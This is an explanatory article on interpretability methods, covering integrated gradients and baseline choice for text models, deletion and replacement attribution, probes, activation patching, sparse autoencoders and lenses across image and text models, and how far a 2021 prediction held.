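The choice of baseline can change which word scores highest. Suppose a toy model represents each word by one number, 3 for "very" and 2 for "good", and its output for "very good" is their product, 6. The gradient for one word is the current value of the other. With a baseline of 1 for each word, "very" moves from 1 to 3, a difference of 2. Meanwhile, "good" moves from 1 to 2 and averages 1.5, so "very" scores 2 × 1.5 = 3.

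| Baseline for both words | Output at baseline | Score of "very" | Score of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The words rank in opposite orders with baselines 1 and −1, although the model's output is the same at both baselines and both sets of scores correctly add up to 5. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, list four baselines for text: zeros, the padding token, a mask token and the average of all embeddings. They recommend one at which the model's output is close to zero. That rule is sensible, but 1 and −1 satisfy it equally well here.

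### Paths through real words

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a path that stays near the vocabulary:

1. Start from the word's embedding and find its nearest neighbours among the other words.
2. Choose the neighbour that needs the least adjustment to lie between the current word and the baseline in every coordinate.
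3. Make the adjustment, and use the result as the next point on the path.
4. Repeat from that neighbour until the path has enough points, then finish at the baseline.

The tests used three BERT-type models and three collections of film reviews. They blanked the 20% of words with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the model's original prediction fell. On one collection, the probability typically fell to about 39% of its original value with integrated gradients and to about 28% with the new method. The new method did better in eight of the nine combinations of model and collection, and people who compared the explanations for two of the models also preferred it.

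The points on the path were closer to words than before, but they still weren't words. Most of the improvement also didn't depend on choosing the neighbours carefully. When Sanyal and Ren picked words at random from the whole vocabulary instead, they kept about two-thirds of the improvement on one collection and about nine-tenths on another.

Enguehard found that a better baseline helped more than a better path. BERT is trained to fill in words replaced by a mask token, so it has learned to treat that token as a missing word. With the mask token as the baseline, ordinary integrated gradients beat the discretized version in 26 of 27 comparisons on the same models and collections. In the test just described, the probability fell to about 14%. The two studies seem comparable on that test, because multiplying each input by its gradient, which requires no baseline, scored almost the same in both.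 Much of the damage blamed on the path through non-words may therefore have come from using the padding token as the baseline.

Another repair changes one word at a time while keeping the rest of the sentence intact, so the model never reads a sentence made entirely of half-words. This did better than ordinary integrated gradients in 23 of the 27 comparisons, and Enguehard reports that it worked about equally well with either baseline token. In principle, though, the scores still depend on the baseline. In the toy example, "very" and "good" score 4 and 3 with a baseline of 1, but 8 and 9 with a baseline of −1. The scores also no longer add up to the change in the output. And the method needs a separate path for every word, so explaining BERT's outputs for 2,000 long reviews took about five days.

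*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) reports gains on almost all its measures with another path that stays close to words. Aghababaei and colleagues left the 2021 version out of their comparison because it required a lot of computation and had shown no consistent benefit on RoBERTa, a BERT-type model.

### Newer language models

The mask token doesn't help with most current language models, which are trained to predict the next token and never on masked text. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested integrated gradients on six such models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using a long-passage completion task and a translation task. They blanked the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell.

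Integrated gradients always beat choosing tokens at random. But compared with multiplying each input by its gradient, it was clearly better in only one of the 12 combinations of model and task, about equal in five and worse in six. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on long passages, the average fall was 0.69 for integrated gradients, 1.12 for the simpler method and 0.23 for random tokens. The test replaced tokens with zero vectors, and the path in the worked example also starts from zero vectors, so this choice probably didn't put integrated gradients at a disadvantage.

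Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the beginning of the path. When every embedding is close to zero, the input is unlike any text, and the model attends heavily to the earliest positions whatever they contain. Gradients are also large in this part of the path, so it dominates the average. Further along the path, the highest scores often go to words such as "and". In their example, the model predicts that someone is a "liberal" mainly because of the word "Columbia", but integrated gradients obscures this by giving too much credit to the start of the sentence.

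By contrast, *GrAInS* (2025) reports that integrated gradients was the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared, in both language models and vision-language models. However, it used the scores to choose tokens for building steering vectors, not to predict the effect of blanking them. Even in Liu's study, integrated gradients did best on translation with the largest Gemma model. Whether the method works may well depend on the model and the task, which makes it hard to know whether to trust it on a new one.

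### Deleting and replacing words

Another approach avoids the path by removing a word and measuring the change in the output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines influence this way, and notes that accurate methods for finding influential tokens often require a lot of computation. Testing each token of a 1,000-token prompt separately takes 1,000 runs of the model. It also misses evidence that appears more than once in the text. If a review calls a film "dreadful" and later "awful", deleting either word may leave the verdict unchanged, so both score about zero. Deleting groups of words would reveal their combined influence, but there are far too many groups to test them all.

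A language model can also produce plausible text from memory when part of its input is deleted. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) gives this as the reason that deletion had a limited effect for every method it tested. If someone deletes the sentence saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and the model still answers "Paris", they learn little from that answer.

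Replacing a word with a special token keeps the other words in place. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses the token that marks the end of a text. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask token and claims that this removes the word's meaning without making the input unlike the training data. That is plausible for BERT, which trained on masks, but doubtful for a model that didn't. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains the difference with two conditions: the scores must predict the effect of altering the input, and the model must have trained on inputs altered in that way. Gradient methods generally fail the first condition, because sensitivity to tiny changes doesn't predict the effect of removing a whole word. Replacement methods generally fail the second.

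The contrast with images is clearest in models that take both images and text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) removes part of a picture by blurring it and part of a question by replacing it with padding tokens. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) applies integrated gradients to one model, using a black image as the baseline for the picture and padding as the baseline for the words. A blurred region looks like part of an out-of-focus photograph, but ordinary text never contains padding in the middle of a sentence. If a test that uses blurring and padding finds that the model relied more on the question than on the picture, this may be partly because padding is a more drastic change than blurring.

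The choice of baseline is also a problem for attribution on images. Under the formula above, a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline, so a black dog's coat scores zero even if the classifier depends on it. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods is highly sensitive to how the test removes parts of the input. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that some tests compare methods unfairly because they remove information in proportion to the scores, so a method with higher scores on average has a different amount of information removed.

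Counterfactual sentences come closest to meeting the second condition. One replaces "good" in "the film was good" with "bad", instead of blanking it, and compares the outputs. Both sentences are ordinary English, but the result describes the contrast between two words rather than scoring one of them. Changing "good" to "bad" may reverse the verdict, while changing it to "great" hardly matters. Someone also has to choose replacements that keep the rest of the sentence sensible, which is easy for a film review but hard for a legal argument.

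### Working with activations

Many interpretability methods don't need to alter the input. A token's embedding is one of perhaps 50,000 fixed vectors, but each layer of a language model mixes in information from the surrounding text, so the same word soon has a different vector in every sentence. These later vectors aren't limited to a fixed set, so researchers can change them slightly, average them or draw a boundary between them, as in an image model, and the next layer can process the result.

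A linear probe is the simplest such method. To build one for "dog", a researcher collects activation vectors $h$ from inputs that involve dogs and inputs that don't, then fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w^{\top}h + b$ is positive for the first group and negative for the second. The procedure is the same for photographs and sentences. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. If most of the sentences about dogs mention walks, the direction may represent "walk" instead of "dog".

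Activation patching tests use directly, by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. Take the prompts "A puppy is a young" and "A kitten is a young", and let $d$ be the model's score for "dog" minus its score for "cat":

1. Run both prompts. Suppose $d$ is 4 for the puppy prompt and −4 for the kitten prompt.
2. Save the activation at one layer and position of the puppy run.
3. Run the kitten prompt again, but put the saved activation in place of the one at the same layer and position.
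4. If $d$ rises to 2, the patch has restored $(2-(-4))/(4-(-4)) = 75\%$ of the difference.

A high share indicates that this activation carries much of what distinguishes the two prompts. Patching needs no invented baseline, because the replacement comes from a real input. It applies the same method as the counterfactual sentence, but inside the network, and it has the same limitation. The result is specific to the comparison between puppies and kittens, and another comparison might point to another layer. Activations make it easier to intervene, but combining one run's activation with the rest of another run may produce a state that no real input would.

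Sparse autoencoders, described earlier, are a third method. Their main advantage is that they find a dictionary of directions at once, so the researcher doesn't need to name the concept in advance. They are not always the best tool for a concept the researcher can name. *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines outperform them at steering language models.

Applying attribution to activations doesn't by itself make it reliable. *AxBench* applies integrated gradients to a model's inner states, but the method still requires a baseline, for which it uses the embedding of a single space. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 sparse-autoencoder features by attribution, then steered the model with each feature to check the scores. SHAP is a method from game theory that averages a part's contribution over many combinations of the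 other parts. For a linear classifier, the scores from SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of only 0.26 with how much each feature mattered, and of about zero with the direction of its effect. The classifier's own weights, which require no extra computation, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction. When a small nonlinear network replaced the linear classifier, the correlation with importance was 0.28, and no attribution method reliably predicted the direction.

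### From language models back to images

The 2021 post on the natural abstraction hypothesis predicted that methods would spread from image classifiers to language models. Several have since spread from language models to image models. For example, sparse autoencoders became popular as a way to read language models, and researchers now train them on image models and vision-language models. The underlying idea, sparse coding, goes back to work in the 1990s on patches of natural photographs.

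The autoencoders need little adaptation because they only receive vectors. In the six contrastive models that Dhimoïla and colleagues studied, ordinary dictionaries reproduced between 75% and 88% of the variation in the models' vectors. The remaining 12 to 25% could contain concepts that the dictionaries miss. They also note that retraining the same kind of autoencoder from a different random start often gives a substantially different dictionary. A feature that appears in a text model's dictionary but not in an image model's is therefore weak evidence that the image model lacks the concept.

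Researchers have also extended vocabulary lenses from text to images. The basic version takes a vector $h$ from an inner layer and multiplies it by each word's output vector $u_t$, as though $h$ came from the end of the network. The words with the highest values of $u_t^{\top}h$ roughly indicate what $h$ represents. Neo and colleagues applied this method to image patches, which in later layers decoded to words for the objects shown there. The Jacobian lens, which accounts for the layers between $h$ and the output, has been applied even to image classifiers that never received text, with the partial success described earlier.

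### Where images and text still differ

A lens needs a list of names, and a language model's vocabulary supplies tens of thousands. Each input position in a language model also begins as one of those names, but a patch of a photograph has no name to begin with. The patch may show some brown fur and the edge of a cushion, and nothing in the model determines whether to call it "fur", "dog" or "sofa". An image classifier has names only for its own categories, and a model trained without labels has none, so Murphy and Brostow had to add a classifier to the DINO models.

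The concept "dog" also has a definite place in a sentence but spreads over many patches of a picture. To compare the two, Wybitul and colleagues had to combine the patches into one vector. They gave more weight to patches near the centre and to those most similar to the word's direction. This weighting is reasonable but favours finding a match, so it is important that they had a separate model check the resulting pictures.

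Most language models process text in order, so the activation at a word reflects only the text up to that point. At "bank" in "the bank of the river", the model has not yet reached "river", so a probe for riverbanks would do better a few words later. In a typical vision transformer, every patch can draw on the whole image. The best position in text also changes with depth. Wybitul and colleagues adapted a method that reads a concept from the last position of a prompt, but took the activations at the word itself, because in early layers the information had not yet moved to other positions. Position also affected the steering test of sparse-autoencoder features in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. The scores were more accurate for steering only the last token, which they described, than for steering every token.

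Naming a feature is another source of error. Researchers usually look at the inputs that activate it most and describe what they have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that a unit's top sentences could suggest one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. The same was true of directions that combine many units. Each dataset covers only a small part of the range of possible sentences, so the patterns people saw partly reflected the dataset.

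The problem also affects images, as the earlier example of dogs on grass shows, and newer methods have not removed it. Wybitul and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders for images and text together carry the same risk when researchers interpret features only through the dataset examples that activate them. This risk is particularly serious when comparing features across modalities, because the examples for an image feature and a text feature nearly always come from different datasets. Researchers could give two features the same label when they respond to different things, or different labels when they respond to the same thing. Checking each label on several datasets, and then changing the feature to see whether the output changes as the label implies, would catch many of these errors.

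### How far the 2021 guess was right

The post's guess that every hurdle could be overcome has held up well for probes, patching, steering and feature dictionaries. These methods work on vectors, and the difference between pixels and tokens hardly affects them after the first layers. The guess held only in a weaker sense for constructing inputs, as the previous section explained.

It has not yet held for attribution to the input. In BERT-type models, a trained mask token solved much of the problem of finding a neutral baseline, but most newer models have no equivalent, and the evidence on integrated gradients in those models is contradictory. The discreteness of text only partly explains the difficulty, since nobody has found a neutral baseline for images either. For now, it is easier to check whether an image model and a text model both have a concept of a dog than whether they use the same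 evidence to recognise dogs.
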